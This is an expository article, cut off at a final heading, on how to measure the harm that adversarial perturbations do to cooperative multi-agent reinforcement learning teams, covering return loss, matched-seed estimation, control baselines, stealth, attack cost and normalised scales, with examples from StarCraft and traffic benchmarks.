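# Measuring the damage of adversarial perturbations in cooperative multi-agent systems: team return loss, stealth and attack cost

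## Cooperative teams, perturbations and the purpose of an attack score

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-making programs, called agents, to work as a team. Each agent learns by trial and error which actions to take, and all of them receive the same reward, so none gains at its teammates' expense. Researchers study the method for jobs such as traffic-light control, power-grid management and flying groups of drones. Since about 2020, some have also studied what happens to a trained team when somebody interferes with one of its members. An attack score usually measures how much reward the team loses, and sometimes also how hard the interference was to notice and how much effort it took.

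### The formal model of a team

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the true situation, with a probability distribution for the first one;
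- a set of actions for each agent, where all agents act at the same moment and their choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which yields one number for the whole team;
- a set of local observations for each agent, and a function that gives their probabilities;
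- a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

Usually only one of the last two does any work. If the episode has a fixed end, $\gamma$ can simply be 1.

A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for acting. It maps what the agent has observed and done so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The policies of all the agents make up the joint policy $\pi$. The return is the sum of the team's rewards over one episode, with later rewards discounted, and its expected value is

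$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

The expectation averages over every source of randomness: the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any random action choices. For tasks of realistic size, researchers average the return over some hundreds of episodes instead of computing the expectation exactly, so every published $J$ is an estimate.

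*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), for example, introduced a widely used benchmark of short battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each unit in the team has its own agent. On the map 2s3z, five agents control two Stalkers and three Zealots (two types of soldier) against an identical army run by the game's scripted AI. Each agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of the units within a radius of nine, and nothing about the rest of the map. It can shoot only within a radius of six. When a teammate drops out of view, the agent cannot tell whether that teammate has died, moved away or come under an attacker's control.

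Most such teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use any information in the simulator, including the full state and every agent's observations, but afterwards each agent must act on its own history alone. QMIX, which was used to train many of the teams that researchers have attacked, does this by training a network that combines each agent's value estimate into one estimate for the team.

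### What an attacker can change

In *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) surveyed 57 papers on attacks and defences at execution time, when the policies are already fixed. They found five routes of attack: changing an agent's observations, changing its actions, altering messages between agents, sending malicious messages, and having an adversary act in the shared environment to mislead the others.

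Observation attacks are the most familiar. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic form, in which the victim receives $\tilde{o}_t = o_t + \epsilon$ in place of $o_t$ and the attacker chooses $\epsilon$. For action attacks, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a mixture, $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, in which the victim follows a bad policy $\hat{\pi}$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its own policy otherwise. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 when they perturb one agent and to 0.1 when they perturb all of them. An attacker can also take over a team member and replace its policy. Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, study this case with several malicious members that share what they observe.

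Some of these differences are invisible to the rest of the team. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that teammates notice a victim's misbehaviour only through its actions, whether the attacker changed the actions directly or fed the victim false observations. The two kinds of attack can also reduce the team's return by almost the same amount. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one Stalker on the 2s3z map both ways. Direct control of its actions lowered the average return by 10.65 points, and false observations lowered it by 10.62. However, the attacker has to control the agent to change its actions directly, but needs access only to its inputs to feed it false observations.

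In a training-time attack, the attacker tampers with the learning process, which produces a different team. Measuring the harm requires training a second team without the tampering, and even two untampered runs differ by chance. Return-based scores are much easier to define for test-time attacks because the original policies remain available for comparison.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker can read the parameters of the victim's policy and a black-box attacker can't, though "black-box" covers a wide range of assumptions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks access assumptions by how often they would hold in practice, from observations only, to pairs of observations and actions, to policy weights. Standen and colleagues add a class of attacks that use no information about the target, such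 as random noise. Some attacks combine white-box and black-box methods. Lin and colleagues query the agent as a black box to learn which action would hurt the team most, then use the victim's parameters to find the false observation that triggers that action.

### How the test environments score a team

The scale of a return depends on how the designers define the reward function. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the default reward is the damage dealt to the enemy, plus 10 per kill and 200 for winning, rescaled so that the best possible return is about 20 (*Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, 2022). However, the benchmark's main measure is the win rate.

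The return and the win rate can give very different measures of the damage from one attack. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the return fell by 53%, from 20 to 9.4, while the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The team kept nearly half its return without winning because it still earned reward for the damage it dealt before losing. A 53% loss of return therefore does not mean that the team is half as good. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, likewise warn that a higher return does not always come with a higher win rate, but they report returns as their main result because the algorithms optimise the return. Returns can also exceed the nominal maximum of 20. One of their algorithms averaged 21.15 on a map where three Stalkers fight five Zealots, probably because the enemy's shields regenerate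 and the team earns reward for breaking them again.

Google Research Football (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) is a simulated football game with two reward functions. The first gives +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The second also gives 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones on the opponent's side, up to 1 in all, and adds the reward for any remaining zones when the team scores. In a scenario that ends with the first goal, the maximum is therefore 1 under the first function, as in *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and 2 under the second, as in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An attack that stops the same goal can look up to twice as harmful under the second function. For full matches, Kurach and colleagues report the average goal difference, which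 is easier to interpret.

The particle tasks are small two-dimensional games in which dots move around landmarks, and in some of them the reward is a penalty for distance, so that even an excellent team has a negative return. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and some items need several agents at once. Its returns normally run from 0 to 1, although the version in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) also deducts 0.002 for movement. Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine algorithms on tasks from three of these families, which puts the scales side by side:

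| Task | What the team earns reward for | Average return, worst to best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | damage, kills, winning | 12.0 to 20.4 |
| Particles, Spread | covering landmarks (a penalty for distance) | −204.3 to −126.6 |
| Particles, Speaker-Listener | reaching the right landmark (a penalty for distance) | −30.4 to −10.7 |
| Particles, Tag | catching a prey | 8.7 to 31.2 |
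| Foraging, 3 agents and 3 food items | food collected | 0.19 to 1.00 |

Losing one point of return means losing the entire harvest in the foraging task, but only about a twentieth of the scale in SMAC. In Spread, one point is less than the margin of error for each of the nine averages.

The scale of returns can also differ within the same environment, depending on the reward function. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares three reward functions for SMAX, a StarCraft-style benchmark. All three give a reward of 1 for victory, but they add different rewards for damage or kills.

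A further problem with SMAC is that its battles vary so little that a memorised sequence of actions is enough on several maps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only their own identity and the time step. On several maps, including 2s3z, these agents won as often as agents with full observations. Lin and colleagues also used 2s3z when they brought a team down to zero wins by falsifying one agent's observations. A team that had memorised its actions would have been immune to that attack with no loss of clean performance, though not to an attack on its actions. The damage in that experiment therefore reflects how the particular team had learned to use its inputs, and is weak evidence about how much the task itself depends on good observations. SMACv2 randomises the starting positions and the make-up of the teams, and agents that rely on memorised actions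 fail on it.

### Who needs a score, and for what

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write for developers who want to know whether a trained team is fit to use and who have white-box access because the system is their own. They count an episode as a failure if its return falls more than $k$ standard deviations below the team's average return in ordinary validation episodes. With $k = 2$, a statement such as "fails in 2% of episodes" has a definite meaning for that team. To compare test methods across environments, however, they replace this threshold with a low quantile of the validation returns, because at a fixed $k$ the baseline failure rate depends on the shape of each team's return distribution, which would make the comparison unfair.

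Gross and colleagues also look for failures that no attacker causes, in which unperturbed agents miscoordinate. An attack score does not count these failures because it measures the drop from the clean return, which they have already lowered. A team can therefore lose little return under attack and still be unfit to deploy.

To compare attacks, researchers keep the team fixed and vary the interference. Lin and colleagues did this by directly controlling the victim's actions over 500 games per method. When the victim acted at random, the team had a return of 11.10 and a win rate of 3.4%. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated value gave 10.52 and 1.0%. Two versions of a learned adversarial policy gave 9.39 and 9.35, with no wins. The random victim is enough to show a developer that one erratic member can lose the team almost every battle. A researcher who wants to find the strongest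 attack would also look at the differences in return, which span 1.75 points. The win rate cannot separate the two learned policies because it is zero for both, and the 0.04 gap between their returns may well be noise.

Comparing defences is harder, because a defence usually changes the team and with it the clean return. Suppose one team falls from 20 to 12 under attack and a more cautiously trained one falls from 14 to 11. The second team loses less, but the first has the higher return with or without the attack. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by defining robustness as the attacked return, averaged over a set of perturbations. Return loss and attacked return rank attacks on a fixed team identically, since the clean return is constant, but they can disagree when comparing different teams. Readers can't detect such a disagreement if a paper reports only the loss.

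Li and colleagues measure resilience separately by starting the team in a state that a perturbation has produced, removing the perturbation and recording the return afterwards. Some teams recover well from a bad state but fail under persistent interference, and others do the reverse. Protection against one kind of interference also does not reliably carry over to another. In their experiments, a policy that coped with action noise on every agent could fail when a single agent received noisy observations.

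Some defences only detect attacks. Kazari and colleagues propose one that monitors the agents and flags abnormal behaviour. Until somebody acts on the alarm, the team loses as much return as before, so the defence would appear worthless if it were scored on return alone. Kazari and colleagues judge it by how well it distinguishes attacked behaviour from normal behaviour, and by how much damage an attacker can still do without triggering the alarm.

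Damage to the team therefore needs to be measured alongside other quantities. Niu and colleagues use three measures: disruptiveness (the team's return loss), stealthiness (how closely the malicious agents' behaviour resembles normal play) and attack cost (the attacker's communication, energy and computation). They combine these in a weighted sum. A developer checking for failures might reasonably give stealth no weight, since the team loses the battle whether or not anyone notices the cause, but stealth may matter most to someone designing a detector.

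## Return loss: clean return minus attacked return

The return loss of an attack, also called its disruptiveness, is the team's expected return without the attack minus its expected return with it:

$$D = J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}.$$

If a team's average return is 18 points without an attack and 11 under attack, the return loss $D$ is 7. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to define the damage to a team's task, and *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports it alongside the drop in win rate. In practice, both returns are averages over sampled episodes, so $D$ is an estimate.

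### Estimating the loss from matched episodes

The evaluator first freezes the team by switching off all learning, so that only the attack differs between the two conditions. For each of $n$ random seeds, the evaluator then runs one episode without the attack and one with it. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, and two episodes with the same seed begin with the same positions and the same luck. If $G_i$ is the clean return on seed $i$ and $G'_i$ the attacked return, the estimate and its 95% interval are

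$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i - G'_i), \qquad \hat{D} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences and $t$ is a multiplier that is close to 2 for large samples and bigger for small ones.

An invented example with five seeds shows what the matching does:

| Seed | Clean return | Attacked return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
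| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Average | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0. If the same ten returns had come from ten unrelated seeds, the estimate would still be 3, but the interval would run from −2.9 to 8.9 because it would reflect the full spread within each column. That interval includes zero, so we couldn't rule out that the attack had no effect, even though it hurt the team on every seed.

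Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general result. With standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ for the clean and attacked returns, and correlation $\rho$ between them across seeds,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_a}{n}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ between clean and attacked returns is 0 for unmatched episodes and 0.95 in the example. When the two returns have equal spread, matching gives the same precision as running $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many unmatched episodes. For example, matched episodes with a correlation of 0.75 are as precise as an unmatched sample four times the size.

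Sharma's own data come from a simulated economy, where he compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. The basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired by seed, and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when they were treated as independent. Each seed fixed a whole training run, so his correlations (mostly above 0.9) can't be used to predict those for single episodes of a frozen team.

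Sharma warns that matching makes the estimate worse than independent sampling when the clean and attacked returns are negatively correlated. This could happen if an attack did most harm in the episodes that would otherwise have gone best. Matching also helps little if an attack makes the team lose every battle in much the same way, because the attacked return then barely varies and there is little shared randomness to cancel. Matching matters most when the loss is small, or when two attacks do nearly the same damage.

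### When a shared seed stops matching

Two episodes with the same seed have matching random outcomes only while they run alike. A simulator usually takes its random numbers from one stream, in order. Suppose the attacked victim dies at step 12, and the simulator no longer draws numbers for its shots. Every later number then goes to a different event, and the random outcomes no longer match. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) proposes computing each random draw from the identity of the event that needs it, regardless of what happened before. An evaluator should also give the attacker its own stream. Otherwise, an attack that uses random numbers changes the simulator's random outcomes throughout the episode.

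Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, used event-based draws to test language-model agents that call software tools, and calculated how much variance such matching can remove. He splits the variance of the reward into $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$, which comes from the environment's luck, and a remainder $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, which includes the agent's own random choices. The difference between two runs has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ if they are independent and $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ if they are matched. If $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is 9 and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is 3, matching reduces the variance from 24 to 6 and can't reduce it further. The matched-run formula applies to two runs of the same policy. An attack test compares a clean run with an attacked one, so shared luck cancels only to the extent that it moves both returns in the same direction.

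An interval over episodes covers only the variation between episodes for one team and one attack. Training a learned attack is also random, so Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated their experiments with five seeds and gave 95% intervals over the seeds in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Training a new team adds another source of variation.

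### Which return, and whose

Discounting can change $D$ a lot. If an attack delays a 10-point team reward from step 10 to step 60, the undiscounted loss is 0, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss is $10(0.99^{10} - 0.99^{60})$, or about 3.6. A second attack that destroys a 10-point reward at step 100 causes an undiscounted loss of 10, but a discounted loss of only about 3.7. With discounting, the delay therefore looks almost as harmful as the destroyed reward.

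Papers often define return loss with discounting but report it without. Lin and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a discounted sum, but their clean average of 20 matches the undiscounted maximum of the StarCraft benchmark. Zhu and colleagues define $D$ with discounting and then report the cumulative reward of each episode. For tasks with a fixed end, the undiscounted loss is usually easier to defend as a measure of harm, since discounting is used mainly to help training.

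A bigger problem arises when a paper reports the attacker's reward in place of the team's. The two are interchangeable if one is exactly the negative of the other, and $D$ is then the clean return plus the attacker's return, but often the rewards don't match in this way. Li, Guo and colleagues plot an adversary reward defined differently for each task. In StarCraft it rises with the attacked side's losses and falls with the enemy's. In simulated locomotion it rises as the robot slows down, and in a gathering task for ten small robots it is the distance between them. The default StarCraft team reward ignores the team's own casualties, so an attack that got more teammates killed without reducing the damage the team dealt would raise the adversary reward while $D$ stayed at zero.

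An attack can reasonably be trained on a reward other than the team's return loss. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the attacker does not know the victims' reward function, so it rewards the attacker for steering them towards any of several kinds of failure. An evaluator with access to the simulator can still rerun the trained attack and record the team's return.

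### The StarCraft experiment of 2020

Lin and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of cooperative learning teams under attack, and later papers still compare against it. They attacked one agent's observations, which lowered the team's average return from 20 to 9.4, a $D$ of about 10.6, and its win rate to zero. To choose which actions to induce in that agent, they trained an adversarial policy to minimise the team's reward, treating the agent's four teammates as a fixed part of the environment. The clean baseline is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the clean win rate as 98.9% in its summary and 99.8% in its results.

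Replays of the battles show how one agent could do so much damage. Much of the harm came from the victim's absence. It left its team at once, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then moved towards the enemy. At times it also lured teammates away.

### A changed action is not yet damage

Many attacks on learned policies aim to change the victim's actions. The share of actions changed is a poor substitute for $D$, though it is easy to count. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, measured both. They altered the messages that a single victim received from its teammates and recorded how often its action differed from what it would otherwise have been. Their tasks included a traffic game, where cars must cross junctions without colliding, and a navigation game, where three agents must find a location on a grid.

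The table shows some of the researchers' results for teams that share all their observations. Max-Min Ratio and Strategically Timed are older rules for choosing when to attack, which the researchers extended to teams. The Jacobian attack is the researchers' own and tries to make the victim choose the action it rates worst.

| Task (clean return) | Attack | Steps attacked, roughly | Actions changed | Attacked return | $D$ |
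|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large junction (−28.2) | Max-Min Ratio | half | 100% | −29.4 | 1.2 |
| Large junction (−28.2) | Jacobian | half | 99% | −218.4 | 190.2 |
| Small junction (−1.33) | Max-Min Ratio | three quarters | 100% | −1.48 | 0.15 |
| Small junction (−1.33) | Strategically Timed | three quarters | 54% | −16.64 | 15.31 |
| Navigation (1.56) | Strategically Timed | a quarter | 36% | 2.04 | −0.48 |
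| Navigation (1.56) | Jacobian | three quarters | 49% | 0.48 | 1.08 |

On the large junction, both attacks changed nearly every action they targeted, but the Jacobian attack did about 160 times as much damage as the Max-Min Ratio attack. On the small junction, the attack that changed fewer actions did far more damage. The cars can only stop or go. The team loses 0.01 points for each step a car spends on the road and 10 for each collision, so a needless stop on an empty road hardly matters. The large junction had 18 collisions per episode under the Jacobian attack and 0.16 under the Max-Min Ratio attack, which is about the same as the 0.14 without an attack.

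Lin and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same thing. Their most harmful attack induced its target action slightly less often than a weaker attack did, because its target actions were better chosen. An attack can also change the victim's behaviour a lot without making it worse, as Li, Guo and colleagues point out about earlier work that sought the largest possible deviation.

### When the attacked team does better

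In the navigation game, five of the eight attacks raised the return from 1.56 to about 2.0 when applied in a quarter of the steps. The number of agents that reached the goal also rose, from 2.7 to about 2.9 out of three. For teams that had learned their own message code, the return rose in one case from 0.68 to 1.38.

A negative $D$ may be noise, so the interval is the first thing to check. If it is real, the clean team was usually badly trained. An attacked team in effect follows another joint policy for the same task, and no policy can do better than an optimal one, so if the attack raises the return, the clean policy wasn't optimal. Standen and colleagues had assumed that their agents were well trained, and concluded that their results contradicted this. They blame local optima, which are policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist. The one exception to the argument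 is an attacker that can see more than any team member. It could accidentally pass on useful information, and then even the best policy for the members' own observations might improve.

A weak baseline also distorts the positive values of $D$. The strongest attack on the navigation team left it 1.08 points below its clean return, but 1.56 points below its return under the most helpful attack. The ranking of attacks on this team stays the same, but the size of the loss reflects the team's training as much as the attack. Evaluators should report negative values unchanged, because rounding them up to zero hides evidence of a poor baseline.

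A negative return loss can also mean that the attack did damage that the return doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. On a task in which simulated robot hands turn an object, one version of their attack raised both the return and the safety cost in all twelve combinations of training algorithm and number of victims. For one algorithm, attacking three of the six agents raised the return from 542.7 to 586.4 and the safety cost from 26.9 to 50.1. The individual gains in return are about as large as the spread the researchers report, but they are all in the same direction. The teams had given up some reward to stay safe, and the attack reversed that trade-off.

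### Why a measured loss is a lower bound

An experiment finds the loss from the attacks that somebody tried. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks within a given budget, the worst possible loss is

$$D_{\max} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} D(a),$$

and every attack $a$ in the set has $D(a) \le D_{\max}$. A small measured loss may mean that the team is robust, or only that the attack was weak.

Lin and colleagues listed six ways of falsifying the same victim's observations, with return losses from 8.36 to 10.62. An evaluator who tried only the weakest attack would have understated the known damage by more than two points. The weakest attack also used the largest perturbations, with changes to the 96 observation features adding up to 20.4 on average, compared with 8.3 for the strongest.

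Sometimes the results show that a search missed the worst case. An attacker allowed to strike in three quarters of the steps can choose to strike in only half of them, so $D_{\max}$ can't fall as the budget grows. Yet on the large traffic junction, the Jacobian attack reduced the team's return by 190.2 points when it struck in half the steps and by 149.4 when it struck in three quarters. A different attack at the higher rate reduced the return by 232.9, so 149.4 was far from the worst case. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a larger perturbation limit did not always make their attacks more effective, so their search must also have missed stronger attacks.

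Sampling error can push $\hat{D}$ above the attack's true loss, so the lower end of the interval is a safer bound. If an evaluator tries twenty attacks and reports the one with the largest measured loss, that loss probably reflects luck as well as the attack's strength. Rerunning the attack on fresh seeds will give a fairer figure.

An upper bound on return loss must hold for every possible attack. The simplest is the clean return minus the lowest return that the rules allow. A StarCraft team with a clean return of 20 and no negative rewards can lose at most 20 points, so, given the result of the 2020 experiment, the worst loss for that team is between about 10.6 and 20 points. Tighter bounds are hard to get. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound on the rise in safety cost that grows with the square of the number of attacked agents and in proportion to the size of the perturbation, but it does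 not limit the loss of return.

### What to compare the attack with

$D$ compares the attack with no interference, so it can't show whether the attacker's careful design caused the harm or whether any disturbance would have caused as much. For attacks on observations or messages, the natural control is random noise of the same size, applied to the same victims at the same steps.

Zhu and colleagues ran random noise under the same limit as their designed attacks, and their safety costs show how differently the comparison can turn out. These are the results with three of six agents attacked, for teams trained with two of the algorithms:

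| Training algorithm | Safety cost, clean | Random noise | Designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

Noise did not affect the MAPPO-Lag team, so the attack's whole effect came from its design. For the MACPO team, the attack raised the cost by 63.7, but noise alone raised it by 62.7. The designed attack still preserved more of that team's return than noise did, which makes it harder to notice. A fair control should also match the actual size of the attack's perturbations, since designed perturbations are often at the permitted limit while most random ones are well below it.

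An attack that takes over a team member, or makes it misbehave, needs a different control. The hostile member does harm but also stops helping, and the team would lose that help even if the member had just broken down. Suitable controls are runs in which the member stands idle, crashes or acts at random.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, studied such breakdowns with no attacker present. In their simplest task, two agents on a grid must touch two buttons within 20 steps. Trained normally, each agent learns to touch the nearer button. When one crashes and stands still, the other touches its own button and then wanders without touching the second, so the team fails.

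They also tested StarCraft teams of three Stalkers and five Zealots, in which each member had a fixed chance of acting at random for the whole battle. At chances of 1%, 5% and 10%, the normally trained team won 85%, 65% and 44% of its battles. These win rates are close to the probabilities that all eight members work properly (92%, 66% and 43%), which would be the win rates if the team lost only when at least one member malfunctioned, and always lost then.

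In their 2020 StarCraft experiments, Lin and colleagues also controlled the victim's actions directly. Random actions lowered the team's return by 8.90 points, 84% as much as their strongest policy did. When the victim always took the action it rated lowest, it walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden, even after its team had lost. The return fell by 9.48 points, 89% as much as under the strongest policy, although the victim was little more than absent. Active sabotage therefore seems to have added only about one point, which a test with an idle member could confirm or refute. The weakest of the six observation attacks lowered the return by 8.36 points, less than random actions did.

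The part of the loss that goes beyond the control is

$$D_{\text{attack}} - D_{\text{control}} = J_{\text{control}} - J_{\text{adv}}.$$

The excess over the control is a better measure than $D$ of how much an attack method achieves. The clean return cancels out of this excess, so an error in the clean baseline does not affect it. Someone deciding whether a team is safe to deploy still needs the full $D$, because the whole loss matters to them, including the part that the control also causes.

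### Adding up the losses step by step

Measuring $D$ for every possible pattern of attack is expensive. A tempting shortcut is to measure the loss $g_t$ from disrupting each step $t$ on its own, and then to estimate the loss from any pattern by addition:

$$D \approx \sum_t g_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the attack disrupts step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is convenient for a weighted score that also charges for stealth and cost, because one can then judge each step separately.

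The formula is exact if a disruption changes only the reward of its own step and has no effect on later steps. This condition rarely holds in cooperative tasks, and the formula can be inexact even in a task with only two steps.

Suppose a team earns 10 points for opening a door and can try again on a second step if the first attempt fails. An attack on the first step alone causes no loss, because the team opens the door on the second. An attack on the second step alone also causes no loss, because the door is already open. If both steps are attacked, the team loses all 10 points, but the formula predicts no loss because $g_1 = g_2 = 0$.

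Now suppose the team must lift a crate at the first step and carry it at the second, and earns 10 points only if it does both. Disrupting either step or both reduces the return by 10, since the team can't lose the same reward twice. For disrupting both, the formula gives a loss of 20, which is more than the team could have earned.

| | Step 1 only | Step 2 only | Both, by addition | Both, in fact |
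|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chances at a door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lift, then carry | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A correct formula for two steps needs a third term, $D = g_1x_1 + g_2x_2 + h\,x_1x_2$, where $h$ is +10 for the door and −10 for the crate. Zhu and colleagues define the same kind of correction across agents. They take the change in expected safety cost when several victims change their actions together, and subtract the changes each would cause alone. For steps, the number of corrections quickly becomes unmanageable. A 60-step episode has 60 single-step losses and 1,770 pairs of steps, but more than $10^{18}$ possible attack patterns.

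The traffic results suggest that both kinds of error occur in practice. On the small junction, the Jacobian attack reduced team return by 1.9 points when it struck a quarter of the steps, 8.5 at half and 17.0 at three quarters. If losses simply added up and the attack struck the most damaging steps first, each further quarter should have added less loss than the one before. Instead, the second quarter added over three times as much as the first. The team may be able to recover from a few disruptions but not from many, though a poor choice of steps could produce the same pattern. On the large junction, a variant of the attack reduced return by 141.6 points at a quarter of the steps, 182.4 at half and 162.2 at three quarters, so attacking a quarter of the steps did most of the damage and attacking more added little or nothing.

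An evaluator can disrupt the steps one at a time, in order, and record $g_t$, the extra loss from disrupting step $t$ when the attack has already disrupted all the earlier steps in the pattern. These losses always sum to exactly $D$, because each starts from the return where the previous one ended. For the door they are 0 and 10, and for the crate 10 and 0. They hold only for that pattern, so an evaluator who wants the loss from a different pattern has to run the episodes again.

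## Putting return loss on a comparable scale

Because returns have such different scales, researchers who compare attacks across tasks either convert $D$ into a ratio or use the win rate:

| Scale | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | $D = J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}$ | points of return |
| Percentage of clean return | $100 \times D / \lvert J_{\text{clean}} \rvert$ | % |
| Floor-based loss | $100 \times D / (J_{\text{clean}} - F)$ | % |
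| Drop in win rate | $W_{\text{clean}} - W_{\text{adv}}$ | percentage points |

The floor $F$ is a return that represents complete failure, and $W$ is the percentage of episodes the team wins. For example, the 2020 StarCraft attack by Lin and colleagues lowered the team's raw return by 10.6 points, which is a 53% loss on both percentage scales if the floor is 0, and lowered its win rate by about 99 percentage points.

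The percentage scale is still in use. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on single agents, averages the return over several perturbation sizes and divides the average by the clean baseline, so 1.0 means no loss.

The trouble with percentages is that the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. If its designers add a constant $c$ to every return, the best policy is still the best and $D$ stays the same. The percentage changes, but the floor-based loss does not:

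$$\frac{D}{\lvert J_{\text{clean}} + c \rvert} \neq \frac{D}{\lvert J_{\text{clean}} \rvert} \quad \text{in general},$$

$$\frac{D}{(J_{\text{clean}} + c) - (F + c)} = \frac{D}{J_{\text{clean}} - F}.$$

For example, a team whose return falls from 20 to 11 loses 45% of its return. With 10 points added to every return, the same 9-point drop is from 30 to 21, a loss of 30%.

Multiplying every return by 10 multiplies the raw loss by 10 and leaves both ratios unchanged. (*WMAttack* (2026) divides by $\lvert J_{\text{clean}} \rvert + 1$ to avoid dividing by zero, so its figure also changes with the units.) Neither change affects the win rate, which is calculated from match results, not rewards.

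A bonus for every time step adds a constant to the return only if all episodes have the same length. A StarCraft battle ends when one army is dead, so the bonus would reward the team for surviving or stalling, which would change the task.

### Choosing the floor

The floor-based loss depends on which floor the evaluator picks. Suppose again that a team's return falls from 20 to 11. If the floor is the lowest return the rules allow, here 0, the loss is 45%. If it is the return of a team that acts at random, here 5, the loss is 60%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't compare either with another paper's figure without knowing the floor, so the evaluator has to report it.

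*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) normalises a return $Z$ as $(Z - Z_0)/(Z_1 - Z_0)$, where $Z_0$ is the return of a random policy and $Z_1$ that of an ordinary trained one. If $Z$ is the attacked return and $Z_1$ the clean return, the score is the share of the team's advantage over a random policy that remains under attack. The score may fall below 0 for an attacked team, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. Random agents earn some reward by chance, and a team that an attacker has steered away from its goal may earn less.

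To measure how much a training setting helps or hurts, Li and colleagues divide the change in return by the return that default training adds over an untrained model. When default training adds little, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. This may partly explain why changing one setting altered robustness by as much as 1,123% on one of their tasks. They cap extreme values before averaging across tasks.

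For other analyses, Li and colleagues use z-scores, which need no floor. A z-score is the return minus the task's mean return, divided by the task's standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean cancels when one return is subtracted from another, so the loss is $D/\sigma$. Adding a constant to every return or changing the units doesn't affect this loss. However, $\sigma$ is calculated from all the results they pooled for the task, including those of untrained models, so a research group with different experiments would get a different $\sigma$.

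One can also divide the loss an attack causes by the loss a rival attack causes. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) reports that its attack, c-MBA, reduced the team's reward by 66%, 503% and 806% more than three baseline attacks did. Such a ratio doesn't depend on the reward scale's zero point or units, but it also leaves out the size of the damage. "503% more" means about six times the baseline's loss, which could be 6 points against 1 or 600 against 100.

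### One attack on eight tasks

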